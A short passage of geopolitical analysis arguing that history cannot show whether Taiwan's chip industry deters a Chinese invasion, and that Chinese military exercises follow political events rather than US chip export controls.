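History can't show whether the shield works. China has not invaded Taiwan since chips became important, but it did not invade in the decades before that either. TSMC was founded in 1987, and crises broke out in the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s, when the island had no chip industry. Dependence on Taiwan's chips has not prevented military pressure short of war. He and colleagues expect China to prefer this kind of limited, ambiguous force to a large offensive, so forecasters should forecast ship inspections, a blockade and an invasion separately.

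The timing of Chinese military exercises suggests that chips are not the main motive for China's pressure on Taiwan. China held large exercises around the island in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited; in April 2023, after Taiwan's president met the next speaker in California; and in May 2024, days after a new Taiwanese president took office. It held none on that scale in the weeks after Washington restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022.
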